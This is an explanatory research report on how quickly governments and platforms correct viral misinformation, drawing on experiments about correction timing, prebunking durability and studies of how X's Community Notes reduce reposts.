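# Rapid official corrections of viral misinformation, and whether AI can help institutions respond within hours

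## What a rapid official correction is and how success is measured

A rapid official correction is a public statement that a ministry, police force, health agency or other state body makes within hours of a false claim starting to spread. In it, officials say the claim is false or misleading and give the facts.

In late July 2026, India's Ministry of Information and Broadcasting asked every central ministry to set up a team to rebut misleading posts within two hours of their surfacing, as Singh (2026) reported in *Secretaries told to check fake news in two hours*. By mid-August, an official was saying that a reply should "ideally" go out within two hours of the ministry noting the content, according to Telangana Today's *Govt departments form QRTs to counter fake, misleading social media content* (2026). The two limits start at different times, so a team that finds a post after a day and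 answers it in ninety minutes meets the August target but misses the July one by almost a day.

The speed and number of corrections are easier to measure than whether such a rule works. The Press Information Bureau, the Indian government's press office, has run a fact-check unit since November 2019. By the bureau's own tally to 31 July 2026, the unit had received 79,259 queries it could act on and had published between 285 and 611 fact-checks in every year since 2020. The bureau says it fights false information about the government because it can intensify social conflict, weaken trust in democratic institutions and endanger life. The figures measure the unit's effort, but they don't show whether any of those harms have changed.

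### The terms, in one invented case

Suppose that at nine in the morning a post falsely claims that someone has poisoned a city's water. Taps in one district have run brown since dawn because a burst main stirred up rust.

The post is *misinformation*, which here means false or misleading information, whether or not the person sharing it intends to deceive. Baird, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the word more narrowly in *False and Misleading Information*, an evidence review for the UK Government Office for Science. They keep it for falsehoods that people share without intent to harm and call deliberate fabrication "disinformation", though they concede that intent is often hard to establish. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, an eye-movement study of reading, uses the broader sense. That sense suits an official with two hours to reply, because nobody at the water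 company can know by half past nine whether the author of the post was malicious or frightened.

The company might answer, "Reports of poisoned water are untrue." That is a *denial*, an official statement that a claim is untrue. It may come without evidence and may itself be false. An *official correction* must give the accurate facts: engineers found the burst main at six, the colour is rust, and laboratory staff tested samples from three pumping stations and found no toxin.

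*Debunking* means correcting a claim after people have seen it, as the company's correction does for residents who have already seen the post. *Prebunking* means preparing people before they see the claim. The company could have told residents the week before that work on the mains may turn the water brown, and that rumours of poisoning tend to follow. Baird and colleagues describe the most common form, psychological inoculation, as warning people that someone may try to mislead them and answering the false argument in advance. Giving people the facts first also counts as prebunking. A *label* is a short tag on the post itself, such as "false" or "disputed". The platform controls it, not the water company. Community Notes, the short corrections that users of X write and rate, do a similar job.

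### Four outcomes that can come apart

A correction can change what people believe, how far the claim spreads, what people do, and how much they trust the institution afterwards. In the water case, belief is the share of residents who think the supply is poisoned. Spread is the number of new shares and views the false post gains after the company replies. Behaviour might be measured by sales of bottled water or calls to the hospital. Trust is whether residents will believe the company's next notice.

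Success on one of these measures doesn't ensure success on the others. The company's statement could persuade almost everyone who reads it but reach only a tenth of the people who saw the post, which would keep circulating. Or the platform could delete the post within minutes, which would stop the spread but leave the people who had already seen it just as alarmed. Residents might believe the water is safe and still queue for bottles because they expect their neighbours to empty the shops.

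Most research measures belief. Baird and colleagues report that misinformation has large effects on beliefs and generally smaller ones on behaviour, and that few studies observe real-world behaviour directly. A survey showing that fewer people believe the poisoning rumour is therefore weak evidence about what they will drink.

Sharing should also be measured separately. Baird and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis of 42 studies of psychological inoculation, with 42,530 participants. Inoculation lowered the credibility that people gave to misinformation by 0.36 standard deviations. It lowered their intention to share misinformation by an estimated 0.35 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from a reduction of 0.79 to an increase of 0.09. That result was not statistically significant, so inoculation may or may not affect sharing. Even a significant result would only show a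 change in what people say they would share, which may differ from what they do share.

Measuring only belief in a false claim can be misleading. Baird and colleagues note in their account of research on labels that general warnings to be sceptical can lower belief in true content as well as false. If the water company's campaign taught residents to doubt every post about water, it would look successful in a survey on the poisoning rumour, but residents might ignore a genuine notice to boil water the following month. A sound test includes true statements as well as false ones and measures how well people tell them apart, which researchers call discernment.

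A correction's effect on trust may take the longest to appear. Suppose the water company says at 10 a.m. that the water is safe, everyone believes it, and at 4 p.m. the laboratory finds contamination. For those six hours, the statement did well on measures of belief and spread. But it also led people to drink contaminated water, and they will be less likely to trust the company's next statement.

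Rumours die down without help, so a fall in sharing after an official reply is weak evidence that the reply worked unless it can be compared with similar claims that drew a slower reply or none. A ministry that answers everything within two hours has no such comparison, but it could create one by answering a set of low-risk claims in random order and surveying people who saw each claim, both on the day and some weeks later.

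### The continued influence effect

The continued influence effect is the tendency of a false claim to keep shaping people's reasoning after they have accepted that it is false. For example, a resident who agrees that nobody poisoned the water might still mention the water when asked a week later why the hospital was so busy that day.

The standard experiment, described in *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change*, compares two groups. One reads an account containing a falsehood and later a correction; the other reads the same account without either. *The inhibitory impact of collaboration on the continued influence effect of misinformation* describes a widely used version about a warehouse fire. Readers first learn that a wardrobe may have contained flammable material, and later that it was empty. They then answer questions about the fire. People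 who read the correction typically still rely on the falsehood more than people who never saw it.

*Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (Prike, Blackley and colleagues, 2023) describes two leading explanations for why people keep relying on claims that have been corrected. In the mental-model account, people want a complete story that includes a cause, so they keep using the old cause if the correction only says it was wrong. This fits a meta-analysis in which corrections worked better when they supplied a replacement explanation, such as the burst main. In the selective-retrieval account, people remember both the claim and the correction. The familiar claim comes to mind automatically, but recalling that it was false, and who said so, takes effort and sometimes fails.

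In their second experiment, participants read short fictional news reports about events such as a house fire and a car crash. Some reports gave a false cause, and some included a statement ruling that cause out. Among the 308 people who answered questions straight away, the correction cut reliance on the false cause by 0.89 standard deviations, a large effect. But reliance was still 0.37 higher when people had read both the falsehood and the correction than when they had read only the correction. Among the 296 who answered after a week, the correction's benefit had shrunk to 0.39, and the gap between reading both and reading only the correction had shrunk to a statistically insignificant 0.11. That gap shrank because reliance on the false causes had risen generally, even among people who had never read them. Prike and colleagues suspect that participants had forgotten the details and were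 going by what sounded plausible.

Baird and colleagues call the effect robust and well replicated, and *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* lists several factors that alter its size, including the credibility of the source and the timing of the correction. But *Did he or didn't he?* reports mixed results from three experiments on whether a retracted accusation still affects people's impression of the person accused. One found a small lasting effect, two found none, and the pooled results were inconclusive. If the false post had named a culprit, a prompt retraction might clear that person more fully than studies of fires and crashes suggest.

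### The backfire effect

The backfire effect is the idea that a correction can strengthen the false belief it was meant to weaken. If this happened often, a fast reply could be worse than not responding.

In one version of the backfire effect, people supposedly believe a false claim more strongly when a correction threatens their worldview. The best-known case comes from the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, who in 2005 tried to correct the belief that weapons of mass destruction had been found in Iraq. Conservatives came to believe it more, but when the researchers tried again in 2006, conservatives believed it less after the correction. The two experiments in *Processing political misinformation*, on statements by Donald Trump, produced no backfire either, and belief in the false statements stayed below its starting level after an explanation.

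The other version concerns familiarity. To deny that the water is poisoned, the company has to repeat the claim, and repetition makes claims feel truer. This worry led to standard advice that communicators should repeat a myth as little as possible, but the evidence behind it is weak. According to *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, the only clear demonstration was in an unpublished manuscript, in which people who read a flyer of myths and facts about the flu vaccine misremembered many of the myths as facts half an hour later. *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* recounts that later attempts to reproduce a familiarity backfire failed.

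Prike and colleagues tested whether corrections backfire among people who had never seen the false claim, the group in which this seemed most likely. Officials run this risk whenever they answer a rumour that most of their followers have not heard. The corrections did not backfire in either of two experiments, one of which included a week's delay.

Their third experiment, the most relevant to governments, compared stories that gave readers little reason to doubt the correction with stories that gave them more, such as one in which a city spokesperson insisted that stadium costs had not caused a budget deficit. On rating scales, the correction reduced reliance on the false cause in the low-doubt stories and had no detectable effect in the high-doubt ones. But when participants explained events in their own words, the high-doubt correction made them more likely to give the cause it had ruled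 out. One participant reasoned that officials had said it was not the sports arena, "so it is probably due to the sports arena."

This result is mixed because it appeared on only one of the two measures. It is also fragile because the doubtful and credible corrections belonged to different stories, so something else about those stories may have mattered. But the corrections in all three experiments said the claim was false without giving an alternative cause, which makes them closer to denials than to full official corrections, and spokespeople with an interest in the answer are common in public life. Prike and colleagues accept that distrusting such a source may be rational. A water company facing an accusation about its own water is in a similar position, and it would do well to lead with the burst main and the test results.

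Elsewhere, Baird and colleagues judge outright backfire to be relatively rare, even when a claim matches people's identity or ideology. In those cases, corrections more often work but are less effective.

### The 2026 UK evidence review

Baird and colleagues' review, published in May 2026, is the broadest recent survey of the field. Between December 2025 and March 2026, they searched two academic databases for reviews published since 2020 and found 228, of which 116 dealt with countering false information. They also searched for new studies from 2025 onwards and consulted 11 experts.

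They conclude that prebunking should be the "first line of defence", with debunking as the backstop. They rate the evidence for prebunking as strong, but note that its protection fades without reminders and that nobody can foresee every rumour. They consider debunking broadly effective at reducing false beliefs, though unable to remove them entirely, and say it works best when it is explanatory, timely and from a trusted source.

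These judgements are useful, but the evidence behind them is weaker than the number of reviews suggests. Baird and colleagues did not grade the quality of the evidence or extract figures on how well each measure works. They also did not read every article in full. They used AI tools to help summarise selected texts and abstracts, and researchers and experts then reviewed the summaries. "Strong" here means that many reviews reached similar conclusions. Baird and colleagues acknowledge that most of the underlying studies are laboratory or short online experiments, largely in rich Western countries, and that they show more about what works in principle than in a live crisis.

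There is little research on what governments can do. *What Measures Can Government Agencies in Germany Take Against Digital Disinformation?* (Stieglitz, Fromm and colleagues, 2023) reports that very few of the preventive measures researchers propose are designed for government agencies, and most are meant for platform operators. Baird and colleagues repeat this point, but the paper was first presented in September 2023, so newer work may have narrowed the gap. In the Indian case, a ministry acting alone can publish a rebuttal within two hours, but it cannot label the false post, lower its ranking in the feed or show the rebuttal to the people who saw the post.

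## Correction before, during and after exposure

Several teams have run experiments to find out whether a correction works best before, during or after someone's exposure to a false claim. The experimenters controlled when each volunteer saw the correction, which a ministry cannot do with the public. Their results concern individuals' beliefs and do not account for how far the claim has spread.

### Tags on 36 headlines

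*Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021) was the first study to directly compare identical corrections given before, during and after exposure. In two nearly identical experiments, 2,683 people rated the accuracy of 36 headlines from social media. Half were true stories from mainstream outlets, and half were fabrications that the fact-checking site Snopes had exposed. One group saw a tag reading "true" or "false" on a separate screen just before each headline, a second saw it next to the headline, and a third saw it just after rating the headline. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

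Tags shown after reading cut misclassification by 25.3%, compared with 8.6% for tags shown during reading. Tags shown before reading had no consistent effect, increasing misclassification by 6.6% in the first experiment and reducing it by 5.7% in the second.

These figures combine two kinds of error, believing false headlines and doubting true ones. For false headlines alone, tags shown during and after reading both lowered belief, with no statistically significant difference between them. The later tag had its clearest advantage on true headlines, which people were more likely to believe a week later if they had seen the word "true" after giving their own rating. Because official corrections deal only with falsehoods, the experiment gives a ministry good evidence against showing a bare tag before reading, but only weak evidence for waiting until someone has finished.

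Brashier and colleagues think the later tags worked as feedback. Someone who has just rated a headline has committed to an answer, and the tag shows whether it was right. People remember such feedback better when it surprises them, for instance when a confident answer turns out to be wrong. A tag shown before the rating can't provide feedback on an answer, and a reader who already knows that a headline is false may barely look at it. The result also counts against the idea that false beliefs persist because people refuse to give them up. If that were the reason, an early warning should have worked best, since readers would have had no belief to abandon.

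Zaragoza, Rich and Ithisuphalap (2020), in *Does evaluating belief prior to its retraction influence the efficacy of later corrections?*, found something similar with news stories. A retraction worked better when readers had first rated how strongly they believed the mistaken cause, but not when they had only come up with that cause themselves. The researchers concluded that people revise a belief more willingly if they have thought about why they hold it.

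People often scroll through feeds mindlessly, and Brashier and colleagues accept that this could shrink the advantage of tags shown after exposure. But they say the advantage might also grow outside the laboratory, because "false" tags would be rarer on a real feed and therefore more surprising, and because people sometimes learn more from delayed than from immediate feedback.

### Videos, warnings and a health agency's graphic

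*Timing Matters* (Gunasekara, Sew and colleagues, 2026) tested the same question with short videos. Its 120 participants rated misleading statements, watched misinformation videos paired with correction videos, and then rated the statements again. Corrections reduced belief in the statements whether they came before, during or after the false video, but they worked best after it and worst during it. The headline experiment also found that corrections worked best afterwards, but the two studies differ on the worst time, perhaps because a correction video, unlike a one-word tag, can make sense on its own. The sample was small, and a correction shown last was also the freshest in participants' minds when they rated the statements again.

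Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021), in *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, found no lasting advantage for later corrections. They showed 541 Americans 15 headlines, three of which the researchers had made up. Depending on the group, a warning covered each false headline until the reader clicked, sat underneath it, or appeared on the next page after the reader had rated it. At first, people who saw the early warning believed the false headlines much less than people who had not yet reached their warning, though not significantly less than people who saw the warning underneath. Two weeks later, belief was moderate in all three groups, and the early warning was no better than the late one and only slightly better than the one underneath. On average, participants ended up accepting 1.36 of the three false stories.

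Only the false headlines carried warnings in this experiment, so it couldn't test whether late tags strengthen belief in true headlines, where Brashier and colleagues had found them most effective. The experiment also had no group that never saw a warning, so it can't show how much the warnings still helped after two weeks.

Correcting a false claim while people read it may fail to persuade those inclined to believe it. Garrett and Weeks (2013), in *The Promise and Peril of Real-Time Corrections to Political Misperceptions*, gave 574 Americans a blog post with false statements about who could see electronic health records. One group read it with the errors marked in red and a correction from FactCheck.org, a non-partisan fact-checking service, at the bottom. Another group read the same correction after a three-minute picture puzzle. The immediate correction worked modestly better overall,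 but the benefit was limited to people already inclined to reject the claims. People inclined to accept them distrusted the source more when the correction was immediate, and their beliefs ended up much like those of people who had seen no correction.

All these experiments used tags, videos or independent fact-checks. *Addressing COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media Preemptively and Responsively* (Vraga and Bode, 2021) tested something closer to an official correction, a World Health Organization (WHO) graphic explaining that a hot bath neither raises body temperature nor prevents COVID-19. In May 2020, 1,596 people looked at a mock Facebook feed. Some saw the graphic as an ordinary post, and others saw it as a reply to a post recommending hot baths. Both placements reduced the belief that a bath raises body temperature by about the same amount, and most of that reduction remained a week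 later. Neither had any immediate effect on the belief that a bath prevents infection, perhaps because more than half of the control group already thought this was false.

The people who saw the graphic as an ordinary post never saw the post about hot baths. Vraga and Bode therefore showed that an official graphic can inform people who have not recently seen the myth, but they did not test whether it protects those people if they see the myth later.

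The second experiment in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* also included people who read a fact-check without first seeing the claim. Immediately afterwards, their average belief in the claim was 2.37, against 4.29 among people who had seen neither. After a delay, it was 3.99, no longer significantly below 4.29. Among people who had seen the claim, the fact-check still made a difference after the delay, with those who had read it averaging 3.82 and those who had read only the claim averaging 5.06. The two groups that read the fact-check therefore ended with almost the same level of belief. Correction after exposure looks more durable largely because the claim had raised belief in the group used for comparison.

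### Prebunks that supply facts

Readers who see a "false" tag before a headline learn only that the headline is false, and the tag is useless once they forget that. By contrast, the water company's advance notice about brown water gives residents a fact they can use against a poisoning rumour, or against another rumour the company did not foresee.

Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025), in *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, tested prebunks of this second kind against claims of election fraud in the United States and Brazil. Participants read a warning that some groups were trying to mislead voters, then articles on actual safeguards, such as the testing that voting systems must pass. The American prebunk used material from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a federal body that at the time published rebuttals of election rumours, and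 the Brazilian one used material from the country's Superior Electoral Court. Other participants read corrections from credible sources, mostly Republicans or allies of Jair Bolsonaro who accepted that their own side had lost. A control group read non-political articles.

The American experiment surveyed 3,772 people shortly before the 2022 midterm elections. In the control group, 71.8% said that Joe Biden was definitely or probably the rightful winner in 2020, compared with 76.1% after the credible-source correction and 75.4% after the prebunk. Among Republicans, the figure was 32.5% in the control group, 43.8% after the correction and 38.5% after the prebunk. By December and January, the researchers could no longer detect most effects of the credible-source correction, while the prebunk still reduced some beliefs about fraud. This is only slight evidence that the prebunk's effects lasted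 longer, because none of the later estimates differed measurably from the first ones.

Prebunking outperformed correction more clearly in Brazil, where 2,949 people took part in February 2023. Both messages raised the share of people confident in the 2022 result from 56.6% to about 64%. But belief in false statements about the election fell from 29.4% to 23.6% after the prebunk, compared with 27.3% after the credible-source correction. Carey and colleagues suggest that the Brazilian endorsements may have been less persuasive because politicians made them right after the vote. The American correction could draw on court rulings and a detailed report that had appeared over almost two years. An institution replying within hours will probably have statements to quote but few findings, as in Brazil.

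A third experiment, also in the United States, tested the prebunk's facts with and without the warning. Without the warning, the prebunk improved five of six measures of confidence in elections and beliefs about fraud. With the warning, it improved none of them. The two versions differed significantly on only one measure, so the warning may have been useless rather than harmful. Both versions reduced belief in false statements, which was 19.5% in the control group, 12.3% after the prebunk with the warning and 10.6% after the one without. Among Republicans the figures were 41.3%, 24.4% and 19.7%, and in an exploratory analysis the warning significantly weakened the prebunk's effect on their belief in false claims. Carey and colleagues conclude that the facts produced the benefits, which is a problem for inoculation theory because it treats the warning as essential. A ministry short of space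 could leave the warning out.

These experiments did not isolate timing, so they don't overturn the headline results. The two messages differed in source and content as well as in whether they looked back or ahead. Carey and colleagues also assume that the vast majority of their American participants had already heard the fraud claims, which would mean that even the "prebunk" came after exposure. Participants had to spend at least ten seconds on each article and answer a question about it, which a ministry cannot require of the public. The results do support keeping checked facts about standing procedures ready to publish, since such facts helped people who had probably already heard the rumour.

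### How long prebunking lasts

Advance information helps only if people still remember it when the rumour appears. In five experiments with 11,759 people, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues measured how quickly inoculation fades (*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, 2025).

A text about the scientific consensus on climate change protected readers against a misleading petition. Its effect was 0.74 standard deviations at first, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days. The effect of an online game about common manipulation techniques fell from 0.78 to a statistically insignificant 0.24 after nine days. A short video about emotional manipulation had an initial effect of about 0.30 and, in the last experiment, an effect of 0.23 after 29 days. Maertens and colleagues say in their abstract that the videos' protection can last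 a month, but in their discussion they say it lost significance within two weeks without a booster.

A booster is a reminder given after the original prebunk, eight to ten days later in these experiments. Reading the climate text a second time left an effect of 0.48 on day 29, which was not significantly better than reading it once. A second round of the game produced no significant protection at that point. For the video, the content of the reminder seemed to matter. The effect on day 29 was 0.44 for people who saw a new clip on how to spot the technique, 0.25 for those who watched the original again, and 0.26 for those who saw a clip that described the threat of misinformation but didn't teach them to spot it. Across the experiments, how much people remembered was the best predictor of how well they resisted misinformation.

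A consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025), estimates that protection lasts a week or more, and three months or more with boosters. The longer figure depends on frequent contact. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* describes an earlier study in which a game's protection had worn off after two months when researchers left players alone, but was intact after three months when they tested players repeatedly. A water company can't regularly test its customers, but it could print the same explanation on every bill.

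The influence of fact-checks also often diminishes quickly, as Chae, Groeling and Song (2026) note in *Time is the fire in which message effects burn*. In *Correcting Misinformation in News Stories*, Rich and Zaragoza (2020) found that belief in mistaken reports gradually returned within two days of a correction, even though people still remembered the correction. Forgetting therefore cannot fully explain this return, and reminding people that an official denied the rumour may not be enough to stop them from believing it again.

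### Seconds, hours and days

In Brashier and colleagues' study, participants in the "after" group saw the correction on the next screen, seconds after reading and judging the headline. An official statement is issued at one time, but people come across the rumour at different times. If the water company replies at eleven to a post from nine, its statement debunks the rumour for residents who have already seen the post and prebunks it for those who see it later. Some people will see the post again after the correction, which may undo part of the benefit. *One Dose Is Not Enough* (2023) reports that WHO graphics correcting COVID-19 myths were less effective when misinformation followed them.

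Experiments that varied the delay give little reason to think that a few hours matter to what one person believes. Rich and Zaragoza corrected some readers within minutes and others after two days, and found no evidence in three experiments that the delay made a difference. *The effect of correction timing on the continued influence effect of misinformation* (Jia, 2024) compared immediate correction with delays of a day and a week among 86 Chinese students. Corrections delayed by a day were not detectably less effective, while those delayed by a week were less effective on some measures. With only 25 to 31 students in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

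None of these experiments tested a delay of two hours, and *New Frontiers in Fighting Misinformation* (2025), a research agenda, still lists the best time to intervene as an open question. But Rich and Zaragoza found no difference across delays from ten minutes to two days, and two hours is well within that range. The case for a two-hour limit therefore has to rest mainly on the additional people who see the claim, pass it on or act on it before it is corrected.

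## How delay limits the effect on spread

The number of people a fast correction spares depends on how much of the claim's audience has yet to see it. The best field evidence comes from Community Notes, because X publishes when each note was written, every rating it received and when it went public. Researchers can compare those times with repost counts to see what changed when the correction appeared. They can rarely do this for a government statement, which is usually posted on a separate page or account with no fixed link to the posts it corrects.

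Volunteers, not officials, write the notes. Each note appears directly under the false post, so nearly everyone who later sees the post can also see the correction.

### How a note reaches the public

A contributor who thinks a post is misleading writes a note of up to 280 characters, often with a link to a source. At first only other contributors can see it. They rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X's software turns the ratings into a score. A simple majority is not enough, because one political camp could then approve any note it liked.

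Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the model at the core of that software. It treats each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software learns the viewpoints from past ratings. If only right-leaning raters like a note, the last term accounts for most of their approval and the note's helpfulness stays low. Helpfulness rises when people approve of a note that their viewpoint would not lead them to like. To go public, a note must have a helpfulness score of at least 0.40, have a viewpoint that is not too far to either side, and pass some further checks.

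The score also depends on how many people have rated the note. The model behaves as if every note began with about nine ratings of zero, which means that

helpfulness = average unexplained approval × number of ratings ÷ (number of ratings + 9)

A note with an average unexplained approval of 0.6 needs 18 ratings to reach the 0.40 threshold, and one with an average of 0.5 needs 36. This keeps X from publishing a note just because a few friends approved it, but it also delays good notes. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that had passed the model's other tests and found that a third would have reached the threshold if they had received more ratings of the same quality. Among the older notes in that third, 44% received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

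Processing delays even a popular note by about an hour. Laprevotte estimates that X takes 20 minutes to feed new ratings into the model, then holds a successful note for another 45 minutes before showing it. In November 2025, X added a second scoring model that can publish notes with fewer ratings, so most of the delays reported below come from a somewhat slower system than today's.

### What happens to reposts

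Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed 40,078 posts for which contributors proposed notes between March and June 2023. Notes went public on 6,757 of them. The researchers compared each of these posts with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts whose proposed notes never went public. They chose the weights so that the average closely tracked the noted post's views, likes, replies and reposts until the note appeared. The estimated effect of the note is the gap that opened afterwards. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if each note had appeared an hour earlier, and found no gap during that hour.

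In the revised version of the paper, which corrects a software error, posts with a note gained 46.1% fewer reposts than their controls in the 48 hours after the note appeared. Over a post's whole life, the reduction was only 11.6%, because most of the reposting happened before the note appeared. Views fell by much less, 13.5% after the note and 5.5% overall, so people kept seeing the post but were less willing to repost it.

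Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026) found a stronger effect in a larger study, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*. They collected 237,180 posts from October 2022 to June 2024 and paired each noted post with a similar post that had no public note. They then compared how reposting changed in the two groups from the few hours before the note to the twelve hours after it. This method, difference-in-differences, assumes that reposting would have changed in the same way in both groups without the note. Reposts after the note fell by 61.2%, and total reposts fell by 14.9%. The reduction grew from 36.3% in the first hour after the note to 67.4% in the twelfth.

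Most of the gap between 46% and 61% seems to come from the different periods the studies cover. Slaughter and colleagues point out that Chuai and colleagues' monthly estimates for March to June 2023, when the studies overlap, range from 45.6% to 55.2%. In the 2024 version, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, the estimated effect rose from about 25% in the programme's first month to about 70% twenty months later.

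Both studies compare posts that got a public note with posts that didn't, and the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, raters may agree most readily on notes for blatant fakes, which people would soon have stopped sharing anyway. Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément (2024), in *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts*, a study from HEC Paris and the Sorbonne, addressed this by comparing 575 posts whose notes scored just above the 0.40 threshold for publication with 711 whose notes scored just below it. Notes scoring 0.41 and 0.39 are probably about equally good, but the public sees only the first. Reposts after the note appeared fell by 49.1%, and total reposts fell by 16.3%. So three designs with different weaknesses all find that a visible note roughly halves later reposting but reduces the total by far less.

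The change came from users rather than from X hiding noted posts, since Chuai and colleagues report that X's published recommendation algorithm does not penalize those posts. The effect was larger among people who had never interacted with the post's author (68.2%) than among those who had (58.6%), and smaller for posts from accounts with many followers and for posts about health or politics. A health ministry or an election authority should therefore expect a smaller effect than average.

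Notes also lead some authors to delete the post, which ends its spread. In Renault and colleagues' data, authors had deleted 15.8% of posts whose notes scored just above the threshold and 8.6% of those just below it. Chuai and colleagues, using the same threshold, found that a public note raised the odds of deletion by 94.3%, which is close to Renault and colleagues' result when both are expressed as odds. The University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?* reports a smaller effect from a later study by researchers at Rochester, Illinois and Virginia. Among 264,600 posts from mid-2024 and early 2025, those with public notes were 32% more likely to be deleted than those whose notes only contributors could see. Among deleted posts, those with faster notes came down sooner. The researchers think authors delete posts to protect their reputation, since every reader can see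 that others have found the post wrong. Slaughter and colleagues' lifetime figures cover only posts that stayed up, so they leave out any spread these deletions prevented. Even so, about five in six authors in Renault and colleagues' data left the post up after a note was published.

### The cost of each hour

The results fit a simple approximation:

lifetime reduction ≈ share of spread still to come × share of later viewers who see the correction × reduction among those who see it

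For a note under the post, the middle term is close to one, so dividing Slaughter and colleagues' 11.6% by 46.1% gives the share of reposts still to come when the average note appeared, about 25%. Chuai and colleagues' figures give 24%. Slaughter and colleagues also report results for four equal groups of notes, sorted by speed, which allows the same division for each group.

| Time from post to note | Fall in later reposts | Fall in lifetime reposts | Implied share still to come |
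|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | 50% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | 28% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | 11% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% | 2% |

The estimated reduction was two reposts per post in the slowest group, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 673 in the fastest. In the slowest group, views grew 13.6% more than in the controls and replies 27% more, so the notes may have drawn attention to posts that people had stopped looking at. Slaughter and colleagues warn that these comparisons are associations, because posts that get fast notes differ from posts that get slow ones. They also found small increases in reposting for some posts that few people had shared before the note arrived. A ministry that answers every misleading post, however obscure, might therefore increase the spread of some of them.

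Renault and colleagues found that posts without a public note collect about half their reposts within five hours and 80% within sixteen. Chuai and colleagues simulated adding every note two hours after posting, which reduced total reposts by 52.3%. If a note reduces later reposts by 61.2%, this implies that about 85% of reposts were still to come at two hours. To estimate what earlier notes would achieve, the table below applies both teams' estimates of a note's effect to the share of reposts remaining at each time.

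| Note appears after | Reposts still to come | Lifetime fall, if later reposts drop 46% | Lifetime fall, if later reposts drop 61% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 85% | 39% | 52% |
| 5 hours | 50% | 23% | 31% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 9% | 12% |

These are rough estimates from averages, and the two-hour row is the least certain. The fastest note in Chuai and colleagues' data appeared after about an hour and a quarter, and only 5.2% of notes appeared within four hours, so there is little direct evidence about notes that early. The method may also understate the benefit of speed, because an early note seems to precede more of the reposts and also to prevent a larger share of them. In the 2024 version of the study, notes that appeared four to eight hours after the post cut later reposts by 68.0%, compared with 46.1% for notes that took 20 to 24 hours.

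Widely seen posts also tend to get their notes sooner than average. In Renault and colleagues' study, notes took 15.5 hours on average, and by then a typical post had already received nearly four-fifths of its reposts. Halving the remaining reposts would cut the total by about 10%, but they estimate a 16.3% reduction and attribute the difference to quicker notes on the most visible posts. In Chuai and colleagues' data, bigger posts must also have lost proportionally more, because the average post lost 14.9% of its reposts while the mean number of reposts fell 19%, from a predicted 2,222 to 1,792. A team that can't answer everything quickly would do best to start with the posts that are spreading fastest.

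A study of X as a whole could easily miss lifetime effects this small when only a fraction of misleading posts have notes. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter? (2023)* found no statistically significant change in retweets or likes when X extended the programme, and gives the delay as a plausible reason.

### How long notes take

In three studies of X, the typical note appeared well after a typical post had collected half its reposts. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, examined English-language posts with visible notes from March 2024 to March 2025. *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) reports a median of 15.6 hours between the post and the note. Renault and colleagues had found 14.3 hours for 2023, and Chuai and colleagues 18.1 hours for a period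 that overlaps with both. The samples differ too much to show whether X has become faster or slower at adding notes.

*Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) gives a median of 15.3 hours from a post on X to its first helpful note. The mean is much higher, at 65.7 hours, because some notes take days. Once someone has written a note, raters take a median of 6.2 hours to approve it. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), which looks at health posts, finds a median of 10.4 hours before anyone writes a note and another 7.2 hours before raters reach a verdict. More than half of the wait therefore comes before there is a note to rate. A health agency that already has the facts could shorten that part, and X has let AI systems submit notes since 2025 with the same aim.

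Professional fact-checks are slower still. During the 2022 US midterm elections, the median fact-check came four days after a false narrative first appeared, according to *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024), cited by Laprevotte. By the estimates above, a correction that late would have almost no effect on the spread of the original post, although it might still help when the story resurfaced.

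Notes did worst in an emergency, when officials would most want them. After hurricanes Helene and Milton struck the United States in autumn 2024, de la Fuente and colleagues collected 50 widely seen posts with false or harmful claims about the storms, which together had over 111 million views. Only 10%, about five posts, ever got a public note, and the median wait was 46 hours. Half of the others had at least one proposed note that never won enough support. The researchers found somewhat better coverage after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, when just over 20% of 50 popular posts about the gunman's identity got a note. Both samples are small and consist of posts the researchers picked out as popular and false, and a median from about five posts is imprecise. Still, a correction that takes two days is of little use to someone deciding during a disaster whether to accept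 help from a relief agency.

### Posts that no note covers

The calculations so far cover only posts that got a note, and most posts don't get one. Contributors wrote 857,256 notes between November 2025 and August 2026, and X published 91,670 of them, or 10.7%. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X (2026)* found that 30.2% of the notes X had displayed up to July 2024 later disappeared as more ratings came in.

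*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examined note coverage among 29,294 posts from January and February 2026 that users had asked Grok, X's AI assistant, to verify. Only 3.3% had a public note. When Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated the post true about half the time, so many of the posts needed no note. But even if every note had gone to a false post, the great majority of false posts would still have had none.

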